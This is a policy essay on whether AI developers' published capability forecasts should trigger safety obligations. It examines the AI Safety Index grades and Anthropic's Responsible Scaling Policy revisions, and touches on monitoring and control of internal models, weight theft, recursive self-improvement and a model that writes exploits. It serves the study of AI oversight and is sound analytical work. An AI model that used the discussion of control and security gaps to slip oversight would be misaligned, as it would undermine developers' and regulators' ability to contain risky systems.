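# Holding AI developers to their own capability forecasts

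## How a forecast could set a safety obligation

Companies that build the most advanced AI systems often publish predictions of what those systems will soon be able to do. Some concern abilities the companies themselves consider dangerous, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks or carrying out AI research with little human help. Regulators and the outside groups that assess AI companies therefore face the question of whether a company that expects to reach such an ability by a certain date should have to prepare matching safeguards by then.

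OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gives an example of the gap that such a rule would address. In *Research acceleration*, posted on September 6, 2026, the company reported "strong progress toward creating an automated AI researcher by March of 2028", then about eighteen months away. The post also discusses recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors, and there OpenAI admitted that it did "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full RSI. These statements are about slightly different things, since the automated researcher is supposed to work under human supervision and full RSI lies somewhere beyond it. OpenAI also promised to slow or stop if it could not safeguard a system. Still, it gave a date for the automated researcher but not for a method of reaching full RSI safely.

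### The basic terms

A *capability forecast* is a developer's statement of when its AI will be able to do a specified thing, or how likely it is to be able to do it by a given date. A *capability threshold* is a defined level of ability at which a safety policy or law calls for stronger safeguards. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, which a model reaches when it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat.

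The *Preparedness Framework* is a *frontier safety framework*, a developer's published policy on testing for severe risks and responding to them. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and nine of those policies contained capability thresholds.

*Safeguard lead time* is the time a developer needs to build and test a safeguard before anyone can rely on it. Companies rarely publish such figures, but one surfaced in November 2026, when Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what people intend) and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).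 Other safeguards may take far longer.

### Acting on a test or acting on a forecast

Most existing thresholds create *threshold-triggered duties*, which start when tests show that a model has reached the threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the next level, "Critical", also needs them during development.

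OpenAI's model Astra provided a test of this in 2026. On August 7, OpenAI confined the model to more secure research environments because of preliminary evidence that it had Critical hacking ability. On September 1, the company concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. Within days it had begun releasing the model, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026).

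This design is attractive because a test concerns a model that already exists. A developer can still test badly, but it can't postpone the result by revising its forecast. OpenAI has also made its trigger more cautious than the definition alone suggests. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, explains that the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

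Only twenty-five days passed between the preliminary evidence on Astra and the finding. If a safeguard takes a year to build and is not ready by the day of the finding, the model has to wait. The 2025 framework makes this wait explicit for Critical self-improvement. OpenAI had not yet specified adequate safeguards, so it committed to halting further development until it has. This is a serious promise, but it requires OpenAI to stop when it has the most to lose by stopping.

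A *forecast-triggered duty* begins earlier, when the developer forecasts a high enough probability of reaching a threshold within a set period. OpenAI (2023) had a similar idea in the first version of its framework, where it planned to forecast risks "so that we can develop lead times on safety and security measures". That sentence does not specify a probability at which work must begin.

The 2025 version also uses an early milestone in place of a forecast. A model reaches High in self-improvement when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The company wrote that by then it needs to have made significant progress on the safety and security investments that Critical will require. This works if getting from High to Critical takes longer than the remaining preparations, which OpenAI would still have to forecast.

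The best objection to acting early comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so laws "written ahead of time" might have created paperwork and missed the real dangers. He now favors binding rules, including mandatory outside testing, but for dangers that are already emerging. Yet he also writes that very powerful AI will arrive if current trends hold for "only a year or two longer", and that early government action is at least a year behind the technology. If policy is already that late, waiting for each danger to emerge will prevent it from catching up. Amodei proposes laying foundations now for a faster response. His objection is also stronger against a law that prescribes a particular safeguard years ahead than against a duty to start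 work and report on it, because such a duty leaves the design open.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer publishes a forecast that gives a 10% probability of crossing the threshold for some dangerous ability within 12 months, and a 50% probability within 24 months. The matching safeguard takes 12 months to build and test. The rule requires the safeguard to be ready by the date when the forecast reaches a chosen probability, so the developer must start work at least 12 months before that date.

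If the rule requires the safeguard to be ready when the forecast probability reaches 10%, the deadline is month 12. The safeguard takes 12 months to build, so work must start today. If the threshold is 50%, the deadline is month 24 and work can wait until month 12. By the developer's own forecast, the ability then has a 10% chance of arriving before work on the safeguard starts and a 50% chance of arriving before it is finished.

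Now suppose the developer pushes its forecast back by a year, to 10% within 24 months and 50% within 36. Both starting dates are then delayed by a year. The last column of the table shows the effect of this delay if the original forecast was correct.

| Rule | Work starts | Safeguard ready | Chance that the ability comes first, by the original forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at 10%, original forecast | Today | Month 12 | 10% |
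| Acts at 50%, original forecast | Month 12 | Month 24 | 50% |
| Acts at 10%, forecast moved a year | Month 12 | Month 24 | 50% |
| Acts at 50%, forecast moved a year | Month 24 | Month 36 | 50% or more |
| Acts only on a test result | When tests show the crossing | 12 months after that | Certain |

If a developer moves its forecast a year later, a cautious 10% rule gives only the protection of a lax 50% rule under the original forecast, even though no model or test result has changed. If the developer has learned something that makes the ability more distant, the later start is correct and saves money. If it hasn't, the public's risk of an unprotected year has risen from 10% to 50%. An outsider can't tell these cases apart. A regulator could refuse to let a revision suspend work already under way. Or it could demand the evidence behind each revision, but it would then need the expertise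 and access to judge the forecast on its merits.

If an ability arrives before its safeguard is ready, the developer can prevent harm by holding the model back, but this causes delay, while releasing the model creates risk. Starting work on the safeguard today instead of in a year cuts the chance of this happening by 40 percentage points. On a simple expected-cost view, the early start is worth it if its extra cost is below 40% of the loss from not having the safeguard in time. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. With losses anywhere near that size, the 10% rule looks cheap, even though on these odds there is a 50% chance that the finished safeguard will sit unused for a year or longer.

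The wording of the rule also affects when the duty starts. Suppose the law starts the duty only when a monthly check finds at least a 50% chance of crossing *within the next 12 months*. At month 12, if the ability hasn't arrived and nothing else has changed, the chance for the following year is (50 − 10) / (100 − 10), or about 44%. The duty therefore does not start, and the safeguard will not be ready by month 24. To get the result in the table, a drafter should tie the duty to the forecast date and count backwards from it.

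Another way to leave enough time for safety work is to delay the capability itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slower progress in capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up".

Developers therefore have reasons to forecast earlier or later dates than they expect. An early date can attract investors, recruits, customers and government attention. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings have brought accusations of hype and of regulatory capture, meaning an attempt to bend the rules in its own favor. A late date reassures legislators and the public, and under a forecast-triggered duty it would also postpone a large expense. Banks and energy networks whose own forecasts set their regulatory burden have a similar incentive. A developer might want to give investors an early date and the regulator a late one, or it could keep its forecasts too vague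 to trigger any duty.

### What counts as a forecast

Developers' forecasts are already vague, though not necessarily on purpose. In its March 2025 advice to the White House, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", but on the web page introducing that advice, it wrote that it expected such systems "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The first wording gives an earliest plausible date and is compatible with a 10% chance, while the second sounds like better than even odds. Under the rules in the worked example, that difference could amount to a year of safety work.

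Unlike a forecast, a goal describes what a company is trying to do without giving the odds of success. When OpenAI first announced its March 2028 date, in October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, added, "We may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. The Information, however, described the same roadmap as a "very specific prediction". Both readings are reasonable, because a company that spends heavily on a dated goal presumably thinks it has some chance of meeting it. The goal could be turned into a forecast by asking the company how probable it thinks success is.

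A marketing claim such as "Our next model will transform science" can't be checked, because it has no date and no defined ability. Many statements fall between marketing claims and checkable forecasts. Amodei's statement that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years" has a date and a fairly clear subject, but the word "could" makes it nearly impossible to refute.

A commitment concerns the company's own conduct. In November 2026, Anthropic pledged not to use any new frontier model for research on improving future models during the first 14 days after training it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the pledge and finds it hopelessly inadequate. Perhaps it is, but Anthropic will clearly either keep it or break it, whereas a company's forecast can turn out wrong without the company having done anything improper.

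It also matters whether a forecast comes from the company or from one of its employees. On the day OpenAI published *Research acceleration* under the company's name, its chief scientist published an essay, *An Alien Mind*, under his own. In it, Pachocki (2026) writes that he has "a strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, and that he believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Pachocki is very well informed, but he is writing in the first person singular, and his views are not automatically OpenAI's position even though the essay is on OpenAI's website.

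It can be unclear whether a forecast is an executive's or the company's. On a March 2025 web page, Anthropic cited an essay by its chief executive, Amodei, and then wrote "we expect", which turned his opinion into a company position. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* carries the names of Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and OpenAI itself. A regulator could avoid this uncertainty by requiring a forecast that an authorized officer signs for the company.

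### Four uses of a forecast

How precise a forecast must be depends on its use. *Starting the clock on preparation*, as in the worked example, requires the most precision. The forecast must define an ability and give a date and a probability, and the company must stand behind all three. An executive's offhand remark is not enough to justify a year of expensive work.

*Grading a company* requires less, often just a dated goal that the company has used to win money or political support. An outside assessor compares the company's stated dates with its preparations and grades the gap between them. This rests on the consistency argument that a developer asking others to act on its forecast must prepare as if the forecast were true. A mistaken forecast does limited damage because the penalty is a poor grade.

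The assessor has to settle who decides when a milestone has arrived. OpenAI wrote its own definition of an "automated research intern" and then found, by its own measurements, that it had built one on schedule. In the same post, OpenAI reported that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. That may well fit the company's definition, which allows for human direction, but another grader might have written a stricter one.

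A forecast can also help in *proving what a company could foresee*, usually after something has gone wrong. The forecast's accuracy hardly matters for this purpose. If a developer wrote in 2026 that its models would probably gain some dangerous ability in 2029, and not before, and one of them causes harm with that ability in 2027, the developer can't easily claim surprise even though it got the date wrong. An executive's signed essay may be useful evidence even if it never became company policy. OpenAI already uses the concept of foreseeability when it defines the risks that its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers as including "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm". The drawback is that companies that candidly record their expectations create more of this evidence than companies that never write them down.

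*Punishing a company for misleading others* requires comparing what the company said with what it believed. If a developer tells investors to expect an ability in 2027 while its internal plans assume 2032, it has misled them, even if the ability happens to arrive in 2027. A developer that honestly expected 2027 and was wrong has not misled anyone. The evidence is therefore in budgets, internal plans and emails, which outsiders seldom see without legal powers. This use of forecasts discourages developers from overstating or understating what they expect, but it also gives their lawyers a reason to remove every date and number before publication.

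## The AI Safety Index: grading companies against their stated goals

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technology, already grades AI companies on how well they have prepared for the systems they say they will build. It has published four editions of its *AI Safety Index* since November 2024. The second edition (2025) contains the best-known line, "The industry is fundamentally unprepared for its own stated goals".

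The companies' stated goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task. The institute wrote that companies claimed they would achieve it within the decade, yet none scored above a D for planning how to keep it safe. One reviewer called the gap "deeply disturbing".

The index's only sanction is public embarrassment. The Future of Life Institute wants it to make safety practices visible and comparable, "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

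### How the institute sets the grades

The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3, 2026. Most of it came from public sources such as company policies, research papers and news reports. The staff also sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered.

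Seven outside experts then graded the companies. They included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Robert Trager, director of an AI governance program at Oxford; and Sneha Revanur, founder of the youth advocacy group Encode. The grades cover six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Reviewers graded only the domains they knew well. The institute averaged their marks in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get an overall grade. It keeps each reviewer's marks confidential.

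The existential safety grade is the one that bears on forecasts. It concerns extreme risks from future systems that could match or exceed human abilities, and it has four indicators:

- whether the company has published a credible strategy for those risks
- how it monitors and controls its own models during internal use
- how much technical safety research it publishes
- how much it helps outside safety researchers

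Reviewers pick a letter grade from a fixed scale. An A means a comprehensive, evidence-based strategy with quantitative safeguards, a C means a basic strategy with few measurable safeguards, and an F means no credible strategy. Reviewers can weight the four indicators however they like.

The table gives the existential safety grades from the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025*, and from the 2026 report.

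| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D | D | D+ |
| OpenAI | F | D | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | D- | D | D |
| Meta | F | F | F |
| xAI | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F |

The smaller movements in this table don't mean much. If seven reviewers grade a company and one raises its mark by a full letter, the average rises by about 0.14 points, while a D and a D+ are 0.3 points apart. Anthropic's improvement could therefore be explained by two or three reviewers changing their minds, or by some reviewers leaving and others joining between editions.

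A D is also less of an achievement than it sounds, because the gap between a D and an F mostly reflects research output rather than whether a company has a plan. In 2026 the reviewers found that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy". These three scored above the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. The institute counted 46 relevant safety publications from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind and 28 from OpenAI, against nine from Meta, four from Alibaba Cloud and none from the other four.

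The index may also be biased. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several panelists share its concerns. That is a fair reason not to take the exact letter grades too seriously, but a weaker reason to doubt the finding that no company has published a real plan for controlling AGI, because any company could refute that finding by producing one.

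### The consistency argument

The 2025 finding relies on an argument that the institute doesn't spell out. Put more strictly, it goes like this:

1. A company forecasts that its AI will have some dangerous ability by a certain date.
2. The company asks others, such as investors, recruits or legislators, to act on that forecast.
3. Anyone who asks others to act on a forecast must prepare as if the forecast were true.
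4. Preparing as if this forecast were true means having matching safeguards ready by that date.
5. Therefore, the company must have matching safeguards ready by that date.

Anyone can check premises 1 and 2 against what the company has published. Premise 4 is mostly an engineering question about which safeguards the ability requires and how long they take to build. The argument depends most on premise 3, because it is the only step that turns facts about what a company has said into a claim about what it must do.

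Why believe it? Imagine that the owner of a chemical plant tells investors that a new process will be running by 2028. The process gives off a toxic gas, and the owner has made no arrangements to contain it. When the neighbors ask why, the owner replies that 2028 is only a projection. Either the owner doesn't really expect the process to be running by then, in which case the investors have a complaint, or the owner does expect it, in which case the neighbors have one. (AI companies have another answer available, that no company can slow down alone, which Anthropic uses in its safety policy.)

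This inconsistency is a good reason to demand an explanation from the company. But the company can easily escape the charge of hypocrisy, without making anyone safer, if it stops forecasting AGI but keeps building it.

Some of the institute's own rhetoric has this weakness. Its president, Max Tegmark, calls it "pretty crazy" on the page for the July 2025 edition that companies oppose regulation while claiming to be just years away from superintelligence. A company could answer that criticism by supporting regulation, but also by simply dropping the claim.

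Showing that a company has a *duty* to prepare requires a different premise, that a company must take precautions before the danger arrives if it expects its work to endanger other people. This premise is much harder to escape. The duty depends on what the company expects, and its public forecast is just evidence of that, so Premise 2 is no longer needed. A company that has written the same date in a confidential memo, and never asked anyone to act on it, has the same duty.

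This second argument is a better basis for a law. The consistency argument is still useful alongside it, because a company that has used a date to raise money can hardly dismiss the same date as science fiction when a regulator brings it up.

By December 2025, the Future of Life Institute had moved some way toward the stronger argument. It told every company either to present a credible plan for controlling AGI and superintelligence or to make clear that it did not intend to pursue them. Companies still have a choice, but a company that honestly takes the second option has to abandon the dangerous project as well as stop talking about it.

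### Guesses and aspirations

The consistency argument can seem to ignore that companies hedge their forecasts. Altman said that OpenAI might totally fail to meet its March 2028 goal, and Anthropic has used both "could emerge" and "will emerge" for roughly the same prediction. The institute left out such differences when it wrote that companies "claim they will achieve" AGI within the decade. It seems unfair to require a company to build expensive safeguards because an executive made a guess or announced an ambition.

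However, preparing as if a forecast were true only means preparing for the odds it gives. A company that sees a 20% chance of some dangerous ability by 2028 should prepare for that chance, which may still take a lot of work if the possible damage is large.

This objection reduces the obligation but doesn't remove it. The company can easily address the problem by publishing how likely it thinks the date is. If it raises money on the strength of a date but won't give the odds, it has little cause to complain when a grader takes the date at face value.

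### What the company says and what its AI can do

A more basic worry is that danger comes from what an AI system can do, whatever its developer predicted. Suppose one company forecasts expert-level hacking ability in 2027 and gets there in 2032, while another forecasts it in 2035 and gets there in 2028. Under the consistency argument, the first company has to hurry and the second can relax, even though the second has four fewer years to prepare.

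The July 2026 report includes an example of why a model's capabilities matter more than what people say about them. Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across virtually every major operating system and browser, and wrote working exploits for them without human guidance. A model that can do this needs safeguards whether or not anyone predicted that it could.

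But work on a safeguard that is slow to build has to begin before there is a model to test, which requires a forecast. The developer is well placed to make one because it has seen its unreleased models and knows how much computing power it plans to buy. Its forecast can still be badly wrong, or deliberately give too late a date, so a cautious grader could also get an independent forecast and use the earlier date.

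The objection does rule out using a late forecast to excuse a company whose model has already crossed a threshold in testing. In that case, the test result should override the forecast.

### The silent company

The consistency argument applies only to companies that publish forecasts. If a company candidly says "we expect this by 2028", critics can treat that date as a deadline. If grades depended on forecasts, companies would therefore have a reason not to publish them.

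A company can easily stop being candid, and its public message can change quickly. In the evidence for the winter 2025 edition of the index, the Future of Life Institute (2025) recalled that Altman had urged US senators in 2023 to adopt federal licensing and outside audits. In 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, and the institute noted that his recent statements had become more optimistic. Nothing suggests that the index caused this change.

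As the institute runs the index, companies don't get better grades by staying silent about extreme risks. Its staff found no public strategy for existential risk at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral, and all three got an F. Anthropic, whose leaders talk about catastrophic risk more than most, has had the top grade or shared it in every edition in the table. One indicator in the information sharing domain covers whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge extreme risks. It is one of ten indicators in one of six domains, so with equal weights it would count for a sixtieth of the overall grade, too little to offset much weakness elsewhere.

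A company can also be silent for reasons other than evasion. In 2025 the institute cautioned that self-governance and information sharing were far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulated advanced AI development.

Mistral, which came last in 2026, told Axios that the report penalizes open-source efforts such as its own. Its models are *open weight*, meaning that anyone can download and modify them, so the businesses using them can add whatever safety controls they need. Mistral also argued that it is risky to let a handful of companies decide "behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else".

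That answer is reasonable when the user is, say, a bank adapting a chatbot for its customers, but poor when the user wants to remove the controls. Mistral can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, so if a dangerous ability is coming, its safeguards have to be ready before release. Forecasting is therefore more important for an open-weight developer. The institute gave Mistral some credit for openness, noting that its releases give outside researchers deep access to its models. A company that releases open weights can still publish a safety framework or a forecast.

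Mistral is also a hard case for the consistency argument. The Future of Life Institute complains that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay, and sometimes dismiss, the risks of the most advanced AI. If they sincerely doubt that dangerous abilities are coming, their lack of preparation matches their beliefs, though those beliefs may be wrong. The consistency argument doesn't apply to honest skeptics, which is another reason for regulators not to rely on it alone.

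When a company publishes no forecast, the best response is to assign it one. A grader could take the earliest date forecast by a comparable developer, add some time if the company's models lag, and use the result until the company gives its own date with reasons. The company would then gain no advantage by staying silent. A legislature could go further and require forecasts, but companies would still need a reason to make them honest. Bank and energy regulators have faced this problem for years.

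### Preparation that outsiders can't see

In 2025, Google DeepMind told the Guardian that the assessment had not captured all of its safety work, according to the story preserved in News Sniffer's *AI firms 'unprepared' for dangers of building human-level systems, report warns*. Z.ai gave the institute a more specific version of this answer in its survey response for the 2026 edition, in which it got an F. The company said it had an internal strategy for existential risk but had not published one.

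The institute admits in its 2026 report that relying on public information makes it difficult to tell poor transparency from poor strategy. It also can't verify what companies tell it, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful. Some important work is almost entirely hidden. For example, companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting their model weights from theft, though there are good security reasons for some of that secrecy.

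Google DeepMind's results offer a little evidence on how much hidden preparation would change the grades. The company completed the institute's survey for the winter 2025 edition, which the institute praised as an improvement in transparency. Its existential safety grade rose from D- to D and was still a D in 2026. If the company had a detailed unpublished plan, either it didn't describe the plan in the survey or the plan didn't impress the reviewers. This is weak evidence, though, because much of the survey concerns other matters, such as whistleblowing and outside testing.

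Google DeepMind could make a stronger complaint about its published work. In April 2025 its safety team published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a detailed report on preventing severe harm from AGI. The report proposes two lines of defense against misaligned AI, one within the model and one in the security of the system around it. The institute describes this report at some length in its evidence sheet, but still states there that it found no explicit strategy for how the company will ensure control or alignment of AGI.

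The institute separates strategies that a company's leaders have declared from proposals by its researchers. The distinction makes sense because a research team can't commit the company to spend money or delay a product. But a reader who saw only the D grade wouldn't know that the document existed.

None of this shows that a company should get credit for work it won't reveal. A company that wants the public to trust its preparations should provide evidence the public can check. Where details are sensitive, it could let an independent auditor inspect them and report whether the work is real. Until then, the grade measures only how much preparation a company has disclosed. Regulators with the power to demand documents can also assess undisclosed work.

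### Does the index use each company's own timeline?

The Future of Life Institute writes in its explanation of the strategy indicator that the sophistication of a company's strategy "should scale with its stated ambitions and timelines". This is close to the consistency argument. By this standard, a company that expects AGI in two years should have a far more developed plan than one that expects it in twenty.

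The grading method doesn't account for when each company expects to reach AGI. The index grades every company on the same A to F scale, and none of the grade descriptions mentions a date. The evidence table for the indicator has a column for each company's strategy and another for any quantitative safety plan (empty for all nine), but none for when the company expects AGI or how confident it is. The institute says only that "many" of the companies expect AGI in the next two to five years, without giving a date for each.

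Individual reviewers may have taken timelines into account anyway, since they can weigh the evidence as they wish, but their marks are confidential, so we can't check. At least one reviewer seems to have in mind a standard that doesn't depend on when a company expects AGI. In a comment on the winter 2025 edition, Russell asked for proof that companies can reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, as with nuclear reactors.

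The index applies one standard to every company. The institute uses the phrase "its own stated goals" to compare what the industry says in general with how the industry scores overall, and never compares an individual company's goals with that company's scores.

Because the standard doesn't depend on a company's forecast, a company can't improve its existential safety grade by changing its predicted date for AGI. A wrong forecast doesn't lower any grade either, because none of the 37 indicators concerns whether a company's past predictions came true. The drawback is that a company expecting AGI next year and a company expecting it in 2045 would get the same F for the same missing plan, even though the problem is far more urgent for the first.

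It is also unclear how much the grades change behavior. Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and pointed to growing participation. But Anthropic's overall score was 2.64 in July 2025, 2.67 that December and 2.66 in July 2026. Over the same three editions, Google DeepMind went from 1.76 to 2.08 to 2.01, and xAI fell from 1.23 to 0.65. These scores are only roughly comparable because the panel and the indicators changed, but they show little sign that the companies are competing to be safer. The 2026 report also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause if their systems approached certain danger levels.

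### A grade matched to each forecast

To grade a company against its own forecast, an assessor would record the capability the company predicts, the date and the probability it gives. The assessor would then estimate how much work remains on the safeguard for that capability and compare that with the time left before the forecast date.

Suppose three companies each have 12 months of work left on the same safeguard, and the assessor wants it ready by the date when a company's forecast gives a 10% chance of the dangerous ability. Company C publishes no forecast, so the assessor uses Company B's date plus three months, because Company C's models are about three months behind Company B's.

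| Company | Time until a 10% chance | Work left | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 months | 12 months | 12 months to spare |
| B | 6 months | 12 months | 6 months short |
| C | 9 months (assigned) | 12 months | 3 months short |

A and B have done the same amount of work, but A passes and B fails. If both forecasts are honest, that is the right result, because B expects to need the safeguard much sooner. But B could pass by making its forecast six months later, and A may have passed only because it did this last year.

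An assessor could limit the gaming by demanding evidence for each revision, as a regulator could, and checking each date against what the company tells investors. It should also publish the fixed grade next to the margin, so that a company can't use a convenient forecast to hide that it hasn't done the work. The assessor would also need to estimate the remaining work itself, since a company can skew that number as easily as the date.

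Companies would have to supply more information than they do now, but an assessor could start with their existing statements. When the institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, OpenAI's March 2028 date for an automated AI researcher was about 21 months away. If OpenAI meant that date seriously, any safeguard for such a system that still needed more than 21 months of work was already late.

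## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the company's own timelines

Anthropic has used forecasts in several ways in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), the frontier safety framework it first published in September 2023 and has revised eight times. At first, Anthropic had to predict how quickly its models would approach dangerous abilities, and it promised to stop if its safeguards weren't ready. It then found that it couldn't make those predictions with confidence, and in February 2026 it dropped the promise to stop. The current version has a threshold that Anthropic can reach just by expecting much faster progress, and in November 2026 the company announced that it had done so.

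### Version 1: predicting what happens between tests

The first version of the policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic modeled loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic put its 2023 models at ASL-2. ASL-3 called for stronger safeguards on models that could substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe. GovAI, a research center on AI governance, recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

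That promise works only if the company notices that a model is approaching the next level. Anthropic therefore planned to test its models each time their *effective compute* had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic also wanted a sixfold buffer, so that its tests would identify the risk while a model still needed at least six times as much effective compute to become dangerous.

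The buffer is a capability forecast that uses effective compute instead of a date. It predicts that if a model shows no warning signs in a test, a dangerous model would need more than 6 times as much effective compute. The next test comes at 4 times as much, so if the forecast is right, the company should catch the problem with a factor of 1.5 to spare. But if the true buffer is only 3, a model can become dangerous before the next test.

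Anthropic couldn't make this forecast reliably. In an October 2024 entry in its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, because its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". It had relied on rough predictions instead. It thought the risk was minimal while abilities improved smoothly with scale, but acknowledged that it might need quantitative predictions in the future.

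Anthropic could test its own models whenever it liked, and it still couldn't say with confidence what a sixfold increase would bring. This weakens the case for letting forecasts trigger safety duties, because regulators have less reason to rely on its predictions for two years ahead. The best answer is that such a duty needs only a rough probability, and that uncertainty is usually a reason to start earlier. A developer that can't tell whether an ability is one year away or five can hardly claim there is less than a 10% chance of it arriving within a year.

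### Versions 2.0 to 2.2: the missing definition of ASL-4

In version 2.0, which took effect in October 2024, Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer. Instead, it had to make a positive case that each model was far enough from a dangerous threshold, using informal estimates of what further scaling would do. It also turned one old threshold, a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, into a checkpoint that, once reached, would prompt more testing and faster work on stronger safeguards. Like OpenAI's "High" level for self-improvement, the checkpoint was an early milestone used in place of a forecast.

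The same update gives a rare hint of safeguard lead time. Anthropic's teams were already building ASL-3 safeguards when it published its plans for them in October 2024. The company first activated the safeguards in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, so the lead time was at least seven months.

In version 1, Anthropic also promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It therefore had to define ASL-4 before it had an ASL-3 model, but it didn't have to predict any dates.

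Anthropic dropped this promise in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which took effect on March 31, less than two months before the company released Opus 4. It explained that dangerous abilities don't naturally come in neat levels, and said it would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

In the same version of the policy, Anthropic named new abilities that would call for more than ASL-3 safeguards, including substantial help to the weapons programs of moderately resourced states. So it had done part of what it promised, but it no longer had a deadline for working out how to test for the next danger. It also didn't publicize the change well. The summary on its updates page mentions the new commitment but not the old one, which readers have to find in the changelog at the back of the policy.

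The timing makes this worse because in March 2025 Anthropic was urging the White House to prepare for powerful AI that might be less than two years away, while dropping its own commitment to prepare one level ahead.

Version 2.2 followed on May 14, eight days before the release of Opus 4. Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around its safeguards, rather than from an employee stealing the model. That may well be correct, but a duty that takes effect at a threshold is worth less if a company can narrow it just before reaching that threshold.

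On February 10, 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research. But it warned that this possibility was increasingly difficult to rule out, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole Responsible Scaling Policy.

### Version 3: the end of the promise to stop

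In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that commitment with two lists, one of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

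Anthropic's security recommendation for AI that can automate research goes much further than its own plan. It recommends that any developer with such a system make a strong argument that even top-tier states couldn't cause a catastrophe by stealing it. This would probably require security close to SL4, a level defined by the think tank RAND for resisting most operations by the world's most capable hackers. Anthropic itself planned to complete some "moonshot" security research projects, which might not stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing its model.

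Version 3 also introduced two kinds of public document. A *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets dated goals for improving safeguards, though Anthropic describes these goals as "not hard commitments". A *Risk Report*, due every three to six months, assesses the dangers of the company's existing models and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify those dangers.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". That seems right. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought best, but any company is free to do that.

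The rewrite also matters outside Anthropic because, according to GovAI, frameworks like this one served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. If a law requires companies to follow whatever they have published, regulators can enforce less when a company replaces a promise with a goal.

### A threshold that an expectation can trigger

Version 3's threshold for automated research and development (R&D) is the part most relevant to a forecast-triggered duty, and Anthropic has struggled to define it. In February 2026, the threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress from the 2018–2024 period into one year. Readers weren't sure whether this meant doubling AI progress or researchers' productivity, so in April the company specified that it meant progress. It revised the wording again in July.

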